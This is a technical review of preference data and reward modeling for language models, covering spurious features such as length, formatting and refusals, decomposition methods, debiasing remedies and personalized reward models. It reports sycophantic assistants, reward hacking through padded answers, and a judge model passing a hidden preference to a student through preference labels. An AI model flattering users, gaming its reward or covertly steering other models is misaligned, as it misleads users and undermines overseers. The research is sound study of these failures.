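The sustainability feature's name can mislead. Raters seem to have rejected responses that brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant. In the examples, a beginner asks how to build a website and one response starts with web hosts that run on renewable energy. A general dislike of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of Community Alignment's raters place themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who ask about it.

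Movva and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether any feature causes a choice. Each regression includes only one feature and the difference in length, so the feature's estimated effect may include the effects of whatever else tends to come with it. Testing whether headings themselves win votes would require an experiment that changes the headings and leaves the content alone.

A real effect of formatting may reflect individual taste rather than a shared bias. Community Alignment identifies its raters, and in a model with a separate coefficient for each of them, the preference between lists and paragraphs varied far more across raters than any other. Raters strongly prefer lists on average, but an estimated 18% prefer prose. Fitting this one coefficient to a rater's own choices raised AUC on that rater's other conversations by up to 1.1 points, with the largest gain after 16 conversations.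 Removing formatting from the reward altogether would discard this difference in taste along with any bias.

### Relabeling the refusals

To test whether the features can help correct data, Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and reversed their labels so that the refusal won. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original labels got 8.9% of the safety questions right on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing scores 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. When trained on the data after 1,000 reversals, the model got 46.2% right, which is the 37-point gain that the paper highlights. Accuracy in other areas, such as math and instruction following, did not change significantly.

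This is a large effect for so few labels, given that the two LMArena releases contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering. But the decomposition found a strong pattern without identifying those labels as errors. After reading the pairs, the researchers decided that the refusals should have won. They made no such decision about formatting, which is also one of the strongest patterns. The voters may well have recorded what they preferred, and would probably vote the same way again.

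The test also does not show that a sparse autoencoder is necessary, since a keyword search for apologetic refusals might have found many of the same pairs. The autoencoder's advantage is that nobody had to suspect a problem with refusals beforehand.

The same 1,000 reversals also changed LMArena's ranking of language models. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. Anyone ranking models by these votes therefore has to decide whether to count votes against refusals.

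A feature that predicts labels matters most if language models learn it too. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* using Dolci, an open preference dataset. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, grouped related features, and measured how much more each group appeared in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Then they trained the model on Dolci with DPO. The differences in the data explained 90% of the variation in how much each group changed in the model's own responses to Dolci prompts, and 58% for features tied to one kind of prompt.

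Some of these patterns were clearly unintended. In a number of Dolci pairs, the chosen response complies with an unsafe request, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the change may be a general shift away from refusing.

Bhalla and colleagues also found that it is hard to correct one feature in isolation. When they adjusted training to suppress a single style, such as bold text, the model also made less use of other styles, such as tables and emoji. Corrections based on sparse features had smaller side effects but suppressed the targeted style less.

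### The derivation behind Decomposed Reward Models

Luo and colleagues treat each principal component of the difference matrix as a separate reward. A frozen language model or reward model represents each response as a vector φ, and each component w scores the response by w·φ. They call this set of scoring directions, or "heads", Decomposed Reward Models.

Their argument for using PCA starts from the usual objective with a penalty on the size of w:

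J(w) = E[ log σ(w·d) ] − λ‖w‖²,

where d is a difference vector and the vectors average to zero. For small gaps, log σ(x) is approximately −log 2 + x/2 − x²/8. The x/2 term disappears on average because the data are centered, which leaves

J(w) ≈ −log 2 − ⅛ wᵀΣw − λ‖w‖²,

with Σ for the covariance matrix of the difference vectors. The quantity wᵀΣw is the variance along w, and it has a minus sign. If w must have length one, as in the paper's setup, the best direction is the one with the least variance, which is the last principal component instead of the first. If w can have any length, the best choice is zero.

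The paper reaches the opposite conclusion because it treats a negative constant as positive, which is the sign error explained earlier.

In centered data, a direction can't favor the chosen responses on average, so variance in its scores raises the average loss. Suppose a direction scores the chosen response higher by 1 in half of the pairs and lower by 1 in the other half. The average logistic loss is 0.81, compared with 0.69 for a reward that is always zero. With gaps of 3 instead of 1, the loss is 1.55, because a confident mistake increases the loss more than an equally confident success reduces it.

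Without centering, the average difference vector m contributes a term w·m/2, and the best direction for small gaps is

w = 2(S + 8λI)⁻¹m,

where S contains the average squares and products of the columns and I is the identity matrix. This is the earlier least-squares formula with a penalty added, so directions with large variance get less weight for a given average difference. Centering removes m, and with it the information from the labels.

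The experiments use scikit-learn's default PCA, which subtracts the mean, so the labels affect the directions only through that subtraction. However, two of the three feature extractors are reward models that were already trained on preference labels. That training may have increased the variance of φ along directions that predict a win. This could make the first component a good reward even though the derivation is wrong.

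### What the first and later directions predict

Luo and colleagues extracted components from 550,000 preference pairs from datasets including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They tested each one on two benchmarks with separate labels, RewardBench and Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), whose categories include humor and scientific rigor. For comparison, they trained a single head on the same pairs and frozen features.

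The first direction, `head_0`, did best overall of the tested directions on both benchmarks. On RewardBench it scored 73.5% with features from a Gemma-2B reward model and 86.9% with features from a Llama-3-8B one, compared with 73.3% and 86.2% for the trained head. However, the paper gives 87.1% for the trained Llama head in the adaptation experiment, so a difference of this size is within the variation between runs. `head_0`, which PCA found almost without the labels, therefore roughly matched a head trained on all of them, at least with reward-model features.

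Later directions did better than the trained head on particular categories. With the Gemma features, `head_9` got 96.4% of the humor pairs right, while the trained head got 69.0%, and `head_12` led on storytelling and linguistic creativity. On RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category, the trained head scored 46.7%, worse than guessing, while `head_3` scored 66.0%.

But Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 heads for each category by its score on that same category. The 100 heads are 50 directions and their opposites, and the RPR categories have just over 80 pairs each. Even if none of the 50 directions were related to the labels, the best head would score about 64% by chance. Selection can't explain 96.4% on humor, but it does inflate the smaller gains. The labels of the test category also determined both which direction to use and which end of it was better. The researchers didn't examine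 the directions by hand, so "humor" describes the pairs on which `head_9` did well, and the direction could reflect, say, informality.

### Choosing directions from a few labels

The adaptation experiment uses a small set of labeled pairs to weight the heads, rather than picking the best head after seeing the results. For each category, Luo and colleagues drew 5 labeled pairs for RPR or 15 for RewardBench and computed each head's average loss on them. The final reward is a weighted sum of all 100 heads, with each head's weight proportional to e^(−loss). They repeated this with 20 random draws and ran the same procedure on random heads. The table gives accuracy in percent. Where the paper tested two kinds of random head, the table shows the better result.

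| Features | Benchmark | Trained single head | Random heads | PCA heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | RPR | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |
| Gemma-2B reward model | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

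The trained head is a weak baseline here because it gets no labels from the category. In the first row, PCA heads beat it by 19 points and random heads beat it by 13, so most of the improvement comes from adapting to five labeled pairs. The random heads are the fair comparison, and PCA heads beat them in every row, by 2 to 17 points. Random heads did better in some categories, including safety with both reward models.

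With the instruction-tuned model, the paper reports gains of 7.8% and 26% over the trained head, but those are the gains over the random heads. The gains over the trained head are 9% on RewardBench and 7% on RPR. This model is the most informative of the three about low rank, because its features don't come from a model trained to output rewards.

Part of PCA's lead over random heads could come from how the heads are combined. Each PCA direction is included along with its opposite, so if five preference pairs give no evidence about a direction, it and its opposite get equal weight and cancel. The paper describes such opposites only for the PCA heads. If the random heads had no opposites, the uninformative heads would have stayed in the sum and added an arbitrary preference.

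The results nevertheless fit the theory that very few labels are enough to identify a signal that lies in the leading directions. Accuracy improved with the number of heads but leveled off at around 100. With only three labeled pairs, fewer heads sometimes did better, so truncation may help when labels are scarce. A more demanding comparison would be a penalized regression fit to all the features with the same few labels, which might do as well without PCA.

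### Directions with and without names

Movva and colleagues also tried their naming procedure on principal components. Averaged over the seven datasets, 19.6 of the 32 sparse features got a description that passed the check, but only 4.9 of the top 32 principal components did. Even the 32 raw embedding dimensions with the highest variance did better than PCA, with 12.7.

One reason may be that each component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, so it often mixes several qualities, as the first direction of the twelve-number table mixed length and formatting. A mixture can predict choices even if it has no short description. The comparison doesn't cover prediction, so it doesn't contradict the results for Decomposed Reward Models. But the mixing makes principal components hard to audit, since nobody can decide whether a direction is intended without knowing what it contains.

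Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, instead named the features first. They had a language model list reasons for choosing one option over another, condensed the reasons into named dimensions, and fitted a direction in an embedding to each. For responses from language models, 15 dimensions such as conciseness, structure and depth covered 6.2% of the variance. This is 14.4% of what the top 15 principal components cover, so those components must cover about 43% of the variance. Most of that 43% is outside the named dimensions.

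That gap probably overstates the problem for preference data. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the variance between responses drawn at random from the whole collection. Two such responses usually answer different prompts, so the largest components may mostly reflect topic. Topic largely cancels when both responses answer the same prompt.

Their other experiments show that directions that explain less variance can predict choices just as well. About 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and another 450 or so chose between films. For the dilemmas, the named dimensions explained only 58% as much variance as the same number of principal components, but they predicted a person's held-out choices better. For the films, they explained only 47% as much variance and predicted held-out choices about equally well. The researchers didn't run this test on responses from language models.

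A few features can predict a large share of preference labels, at least in LMArena, but neither variance nor predictive power shows which of those features the collectors intended. Researchers determined this by reading the pairs in the relabeling test, and from labeled examples of each category in the adaptation test.

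## Experiments on features that predict preference but were not intended

Training on preference data can turn a small bias in the labels into a large change in a language model's behavior. Suppose raters slightly favor length, so the longer of two responses wins 55% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is then only 0.20. The optimal solution for the second training stage divides rewards by the penalty strength β, so with β = 0.04 it multiplies the odds of the longer response by e^(0.20/0.04), or about 150. Training usually stops short of that optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

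A reward model can also depend on length much more than the labels do. If length is the only cue it has learned, its rewards will correlate perfectly with length, even though the longer response wins only 55% of the time in the labels. This can happen because accuracy is harder to detect than length.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used this penalty of 0.04 to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a model was told to write better or worse replies. In all three, the longer response won slightly more often than the shorter one. The second stage of training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

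| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

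On WebGPT, the trained model's answers were longer than the 169-token average in its preference data. Singhal and colleagues calculated the third row by comparing rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. A stronger penalty for drifting left more overlap, and the share was then 15%.

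For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length. Language-model judges rated the results about as highly as those from ordinary training. A preference for long answers doesn't fully explain this, because on WebGPT the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model rules out padding and repetition, so the model has to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length.

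They also balanced the preference data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT, this reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. Some loss is expected because the held-out labels also favor length, but the reward model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so balancing the labels on a feature doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore it. Another of their interventions halved the WebGPT correlation without lowering accuracy.

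### Changing one feature while keeping the content

These correlations can't show whether a reward model gives higher scores for length itself or for the extra information that long answers often contain. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one feature and keep everything else the same. A second rewrite then removed the feature. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

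They made 100 such pairs for each of five features and asked three people to judge each pair. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these required expert knowledge. The table shows how often four reward models and the human majority chose the version with more of the feature. The last column concerns a remedy discussed below and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature added | Reward models | People | Change after corrective training (points) |
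|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) |
| Lists and structure | 89.5% | About the same | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) |
| Agreement with the user | Less than people | About 50% | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) |

The reward models mostly preferred padded responses, which people mostly rejected. The models preferred structure most strongly, but people preferred it too, so calling that preference an error requires a reason other than human taste. The appendix also prints the wrong instruction in the prompt for removing structure, which is to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the researchers used that prompt, the two versions differed in more than structure.

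Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. This figure is less informative because the human judgments were noisy. The agreement rate they give for the length pairs implies that the three raters were unanimous only about one time in six, which is no better than chance. Two judges who each independently chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs would disagree on 45% of pairs, despite having the same overall preference.

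Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one response in a pair was a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. They conclude that models amplify slight patterns in their training data.

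That explanation fits jargon well but not length, which had about the same correlation with the labels in the training data as on the rewritten pairs, where people tended to reject the longer version. The models' preference for padding must therefore come from something else, perhaps the language models they started from or some other quality that accompanies length in the training data.

### Agreement with the user

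*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants were sycophantic, meaning they told users what they wanted to hear, and looked for a cause in human preference data. In that data, people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimizing answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

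More recent evidence suggests that the preference for supportive responses is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) grades how far responses in LMArena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment support the user's claim, taking into account whether the claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more supportive on average, but the two responses in a pair often tied, and many of the largest differences occurred where agreement was appropriate. The size and direction of the effect also depended on the topic, the user's openness and how the data were collected.

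Unlike padding, agreement isn't simply a spurious correlate, because a good answer agrees with a user who says the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and disagrees with one who says 1979. A correction that penalizes all agreement would make the answer to the first user worse.

AI judges seem more prone to this error than people. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, three commercial language models chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

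### Labels from a judge with a hidden preference

Length and flattery are visible in the text, but *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge can pass on a preference through responses that appear unrelated to it. The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B.

1. The student wrote five continuations of a sequence of numbers.
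2. The judge computed the probability of each continuation twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions saying that it loved cats.
3. The continuation whose probability rose most under the cat instructions became the chosen response, and the one at the other extreme became the rejected response.
4. The student trained on 30,000 of these pairs with DPO, then answered 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favorite animal.

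They repeated this with lions and pandas, and trained students on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The table shows how each student's preference for the animal differed from that of a control student whose judge had only neutral instructions. The units appear to be percentage points.

| Animal | Judge's labels | Reversed labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
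| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

The transfer was substantial for two animals and nearly absent for the third. A second round of DPO reduced all three differences. The differences grew only with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, where they were much smaller, at 1.2 to 2.3 points after one round and 1.9 to 3.7 after two. This is the only result that supports the abstract's claim that the effect can strengthen over repeated rounds.

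The judge applies the same preference to every pair, so these errors are correlated and don't cancel as random flips do. If this preference shifts each pair by just 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, the average over 30,000 pairs will be about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

In Magistrali and colleagues' experiment, the judge chooses both which two of the five continuations to compare and which of the two to prefer. There are 20 ways to do this, so each pair can carry up to 4.3 bits, rather than the one bit they describe. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a judge could transmit if somebody else chose the pairs.

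It also gives the judge access to probabilities, whereas ordinary AI judges write a verdict. When the researchers had the prompted judge choose between two continuations by answering with a letter, the intended transfer disappeared. The student trained on the judge's labels had a stronger preference for the target animal than the reversed-label student on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The researchers interpret this as a lack of transfer, but 0% means the reversed-label student leaned more toward cats on every question. Chance variation between training runs could produce such a consistent difference in the wrong direction. The error bars in this test and the main one don't cover that variation because they reflect only the number of questions.

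### Remedies and what they need to know

Developers can try to remove a spurious correlate in several ways, each of which relies on different information.

| Remedy | What developers must supply | If that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling for a feature | The feature's name | Useful information tied to the feature is lost |
| Counterfactual pairs | The feature's name and a judgment that it is unwanted | The model learns to avoid something people like |
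| Causal rubrics | A list of intended qualities | Omitted qualities get no extra training |
| Preserving the mix of features | A list of features and labels with the right mix | The original bias persists |
| Sparse non-negative factors | Nothing about particular features | A common spurious feature keeps its weight |

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave reward models four additional inputs: response length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. On HH-RLHF, this raised AUC from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But measuring these features doesn't control for them. The models became better at predicting the labels, including any part of the labels that depends on length. Removing the length input afterwards wouldn't fix this, because the model can still infer a response's length from its text.

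Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual pairs for the corrective training in the earlier table. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original winner. With 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature, the reward models chose vague, long and jargon-filled answers less often, and their average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But the models also moved away from human preferences on structure and agreement, which they had not overvalued before. The new pairs also don't isolate the effect of the feature, since the rejected response was already worse before GPT-4o changed it.

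*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that starts from the qualities that should matter. Crome uses a language model to name qualities such as factuality and relevance, then to rewrite answers so that one quality gets better or worse. The reward model learns to reward these qualities by training on the resulting pairs. To train it to ignore other features, Crome also attaches two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so Crome labels them a tie, and training pushes their rewards together however much they differ in length or style.

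Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench with a reward model that is built on Gemma-2-9B and compares two answers directly. With the same setup, ordinary training scored 81.2% and RRM, an earlier data-augmentation method, scored 82.5%. Crome also did better than both on 21 of 23 tests that reword or clutter the text without changing its meaning. Most of this advantage reflects Crome's higher overall accuracy, because rewording still reduced its accuracy by 19.8%, only slightly less than the 21.5% for RRM.

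A reward model could satisfy the ties by giving every irrelevant answer the same low score, and still favor long answers among the relevant ones. Adding the ties improved the results, though, so models don't rely entirely on this shortcut. Crome's theory provides less support, because it assumes that changing an intended quality never changes a spurious one. Srivastava and colleagues themselves give the example of a clearer answer that is also longer.

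Some of the gain may also come from knowledge in the language model that writes the new answers. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemma-3-27B reduced the RewardBench score to 85.2%, still above RRM's. With either model, Crome's outside information comes from the model's assessment of what makes an answer good.

Biases can also build up when a language model repeatedly writes new responses, labels them and trains on the result. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) try to keep the mix of reasons behind the labels constant in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. GPT-4o guesses which of 25 listed features, such as conciseness or vividness, decided each original human choice. A classifier then assigns features to new prompts in the same proportions, and the language model writes its new responses using instructions based on those features.

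After four rounds, their model's answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 1,709 and 2,412 for two methods without this step. Its length-adjusted win rate was also the highest, at 15.2% against 13.1% and 14.2%. The instructions themselves, rather than preserving the mix, must account for nearly all of the reduction in length, because answers still averaged 1,211 characters when the researchers assigned features at random. Preserving the mix did seem to improve quality, since random features gave a win rate of 11.6%. But if formatting decided too many of the original choices, this method would keep that share the same.

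### Sparse factors without a list of features

The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM), from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, does not need such a list. It computes a response's reward as

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K,

with K = 1,024 hidden factors. Each θ measures how strongly the response shows a factor, and each Φ is that factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. None of these numbers can be negative. The method treats them as uncertain and starts from prior distributions meant to keep most of them close to zero. Training then balances predicting the labels against staying close to those priors.

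BNRM relies on sparsity to split responses into separate qualities and to reduce the weight of the spurious ones. The loss gives no reason to expect spurious qualities to lose weight, because a factor that helps predict many labels is worth keeping whether or not anyone intended it. In the paper's examples, one of the 20 factors with the largest weights responds to step-by-step writing with lists and subheadings. GPT-5, which described the factors, wrote that this one captures instructional style more than correctness.

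The paper argues that the factors are unique apart from their order and scale. But each response has only one reward, and infinitely many sets of non-negative numbers add up to that reward, so the priors and the network have to determine the factors. Four of seven themes, including list-style writing, appeared in all five training runs, which used different seeds, models or data. In two of the runs, the same factor appeared under both safety refusals and unsafe compliance, so the factors don't always separate opposite behaviors.

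The flip tests used 40,000 training pairs from Unified-Feedback and measured accuracy before and after 25% of the labels were flipped. They show higher accuracy, but only mixed evidence of greater resistance to noise.

| Model and test | Plain: original labels | Plain: 25% flipped | BNRM: original labels | BNRM: 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, held-out pairs | 68.8 | 66.0 | 74.2 | 71.8 |
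| Gemma-2B, RewardBench | 64.5 | 61.1 | 72.5 | 67.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, held-out pairs | 74.5 | 71.2 | 77.2 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RewardBench | 75.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 | 80.6 |

In the first three rows, label flips reduce BNRM's accuracy about as much as the plain model's. BNRM is clearly more robust only in the last row. BNRM also used a learning rate five times as high as the baselines', which could explain part of its lead even with the original labels.

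To test for reward hacking, in which a language model earns high rewards without giving better answers, the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of up to 405 responses. A separate, larger reward model then scored the picks. As the number of candidates grew, those scores eventually fell for the plain model but not for BNRM. This is good evidence that BNRM is harder to exploit, though the larger model was also trained on Unified-Feedback and may share its biases.

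The results after PPO are weaker than the paper suggests. It reports that training with BNRM raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 12.2 points for one Llama model and 6.6 for another. The printed averages for the starting models are too low, and recalculating them from the individual scores in the same table reduces the gains to 7.5 and 0.2 points. In a small human evaluation, two experts preferred the trained model in 51% of comparisons and the starting model in 31%. This evaluation shows an improvement over the starting model but doesn't compare BNRM with an ordinary reward model.

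### Separating a spurious correlate without outside knowledge

Two companies could collect identical preference data even if one wants step-by-step formatting and the other wants accuracy and considers formatting a distraction. BNRM, like any other method that uses only the responses and labels, would give both companies the same reward model, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

Such a method could still work well in practice if spurious features usually differ from intended ones in some recognizable way, for instance by losing their weight under a sparse prior. Developers would have to check this assumption on pairs with known answers, because it comes from outside the data.

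RM-Bench provides such a check with its hard subset, in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. On this subset, BNRM reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.488 to 0.123 without being given explicit information about length. But it still ranked only about 36% of the pairs correctly, compared with 34% for the plain model and 50% for guessing.

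## Factor models of individual raters, tested on unseen choices

Most of the methods so far give each response one score for all raters. Factor models instead give each rater a separate reward and assume that the rater matrix has low rank.

### From films to responses

The idea, known as collaborative ranking, comes from recommender systems, where each person has rated or compared only a few items, such as films. A full table of rewards for 1,000 people and 1,000 films has a million entries. If its rank is 5, 10,000 numbers are enough to reproduce it, five for each person and five for each film.

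In preference data, an item is a prompt together with a response, and almost every new response is an item that nobody has compared. Bose and colleagues therefore replace the columns of the table with a function. Their method, LoRe, takes the 4,096 numbers e(x, y) with which a frozen reward model represents a response, and multiplies them by a matrix A with B rows. The result, R(x, y) = A e(x, y), contains the response's scores on B shared reward functions. Rater i's reward is the weighted sum w_i · R(x, y), and training adjusts A and all the weights to minimize

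Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ −log σ( w_i · [ R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l) ] ),

where the inner sum runs over rater i's n_i pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a separate reward for each rater, and every rater counts equally however many pairs they labeled.

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. Each rater's reward is a weighted average of the shared rewards, so B factors allow only B − 1 independent ways to disagree. With one factor, all raters have the same reward. Raters can have opposite tastes only if one factor rewards what another penalizes.

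To fit a new rater, LoRe keeps A fixed and minimizes the same loss over that rater's weights. With five factors, it estimates four free numbers instead of 4,096.

### Three raters and two factors

Suppose the two factors are accuracy and detail. Ana, Ben and Chloe put weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 on accuracy and the rest on detail. They compare three pairs of responses, A and B. The brackets show A's lead over B in accuracy and then in detail, and the entries are the resulting reward gaps in favor of A.

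| Rater | Pair 1 (1, −3) | Pair 2 (2, −2) | Pair 3 (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Ben | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Chloe | −2.6 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

The table has rank 2. Ana prefers A every time, Chloe prefers B every time, and Ben prefers B only in pair 1. The majority matches Ben's preferences in every pair. A single shared reward can at best follow the majority, so it gets six of the nine choices right, while the factor model gets all nine.

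A new rater, Dev, chooses B in pair 1 and A in pair 2. The best-fitting weight on accuracy is 0.625, and the model predicts an 82% chance that Dev will choose A in pair 3. But if Dev misclicks on pair 2, the best-fitting weight is 0 and the prediction falls to 27%. With only one label, the fitted weight is always 0 or 1. Low rank reduces the number of labels a new rater needs, but each label then has a lot of influence, so a flipped one causes a larger error. In the PRISM experiment by Bose and colleagues, new raters had fewer than four labels on average.

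### Other ways to find the weights

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, which allows weights of any sign and penalizes large ones. Training is unstable when the weights and factors are both unknown and multiplied together, so PReF starts from an SVD of the table of labels, which has a row for each rater and a column for each pair. For a new rater, it picks the questions whose answers would most reduce uncertainty about the rater's weights. In the example, Dev's first two choices suggest a weight between 0.5 and 0.75, so a good next pair would be one where raters switch sides at a weight of about 0.625. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

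*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* predicts the weights from a rater's background, such as age and education, so it needs no labels from a new rater. The reward is xᵀΘφ, where x describes the rater, φ describes the response, and Θ is a low-rank matrix. With 20 background features and 4,096 response features, a rank of 3 reduces the unknowns from 81,920 to about 12,300. The paper's bound on the loss from choosing imperfect responses shrinks by the square root of that ratio, a factor of about 2.6. The bound assumes the low rank is correct and that the fit starts close to the right answer.

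The model also assigns the same reward to two people with the same background, even if their tastes differ. The earlier model that predicted each rater's rationality from demographics is a special case with rank 1. Raj's finding that demographics explain little about how PRISM raters use the scale is a reason for caution about this approach too.

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), from Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, tries to account for how little is known about each rater. A network reads a rater's comparisons and outputs a bell curve over possible tastes, which is wider when there are fewer comparisons. The weights depend on how close this curve is to each of K learned ones. VRF also shrinks a rater's reward gap when the factors disagree about a pair:

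gap = μ / √(1 + πs²/8),

where μ and s² are the mean and variance of the factors' gaps under that rater's weights. For Ben and pair 1, μ is −0.6 and s² is 3.84, so the gap shrinks to −0.38. That is sensible if Ben's weights are a guess. But if Ben really does care about both accuracy and detail, the formula treats a mixed taste as uncertainty.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each rater's weights into a shared part and an individual deviation, both of which can be positive or negative. They can measure how much the deviations contribute to accuracy by setting them all to zero after training.

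### Results on new raters

The table shows percent accuracy on held-out pairs from raters whose data was not used to train the factors. The shared reward is the same for every rater, while the personal reward uses a few of the new rater's own labels.

| Method | Data | Raters | Factors | Shared | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | PersonalLLM | Simulated | Chosen from 2 to 50 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
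| LoRe | TL;DR | Real | Chosen from 2 to 50 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| LoRe | PRISM | Real | Chosen from 2 to 50 | 61.0 | 71.0 |
| VRF | PersonalLLM | Simulated | 8 | 90.5 | 95.1 |
| VRF | TL;DR | Real | 8 | 60.4 | 62.4 |
| VRF | PRISM | Real | 12 | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Community Alignment | Real | 1 to 20 tried | 66.6 | 65.4 to 66.3 |

PReF reports AUC instead. With fewer than ten answers from a new rater, its AUC was 10 to 15% higher than that of a shared reward, but its raters were simulated. The contextual method's main measure is the reward lost by choosing its responses instead of the best possible ones. This loss was smaller than with existing methods, both in simulations and on PersonalLLM, which uses reward models in place of people.

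The largest gain with real raters, LoRe's ten points on PRISM, is unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. Correcting this reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, the same as for the pretrained reward model. Eldagla and colleagues cite private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicating that the bug affected the published accuracies. The size of the effect is unclear, because the published accuracy was 71%, well below 98%. In a rerun by Lee and colleagues with a different base model, LoRe scored 59.7% on new PRISM raters and a shared reward scored 60.2%.

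LoRe's advantage on TL;DR also shrinks with more data, from 6.2 points with 100 labels per training rater to 2.4 with 150. In the rerun, it shrank from 2.0 to 0.6. If the advantage came from differences in taste, more labels should make those differences easier to learn. The shrinking advantage suggests that the shared reward had too little data and caught up when it had more.

VRF still has a small lead on real raters: 1.4 points on PRISM and 2.0 on TL;DR. But this lead may not come from the personal weights. On PRISM, removing the variance correction from the loss lowered VRF's overall accuracy from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the shared reward's 60.1%. Removing the term that keeps the factors apart also lowered it below the shared reward's accuracy. The lead therefore depends on how VRF trains the factors, not just on having them. Giving each rater another rater's weights would show whether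 the personal weights matter.

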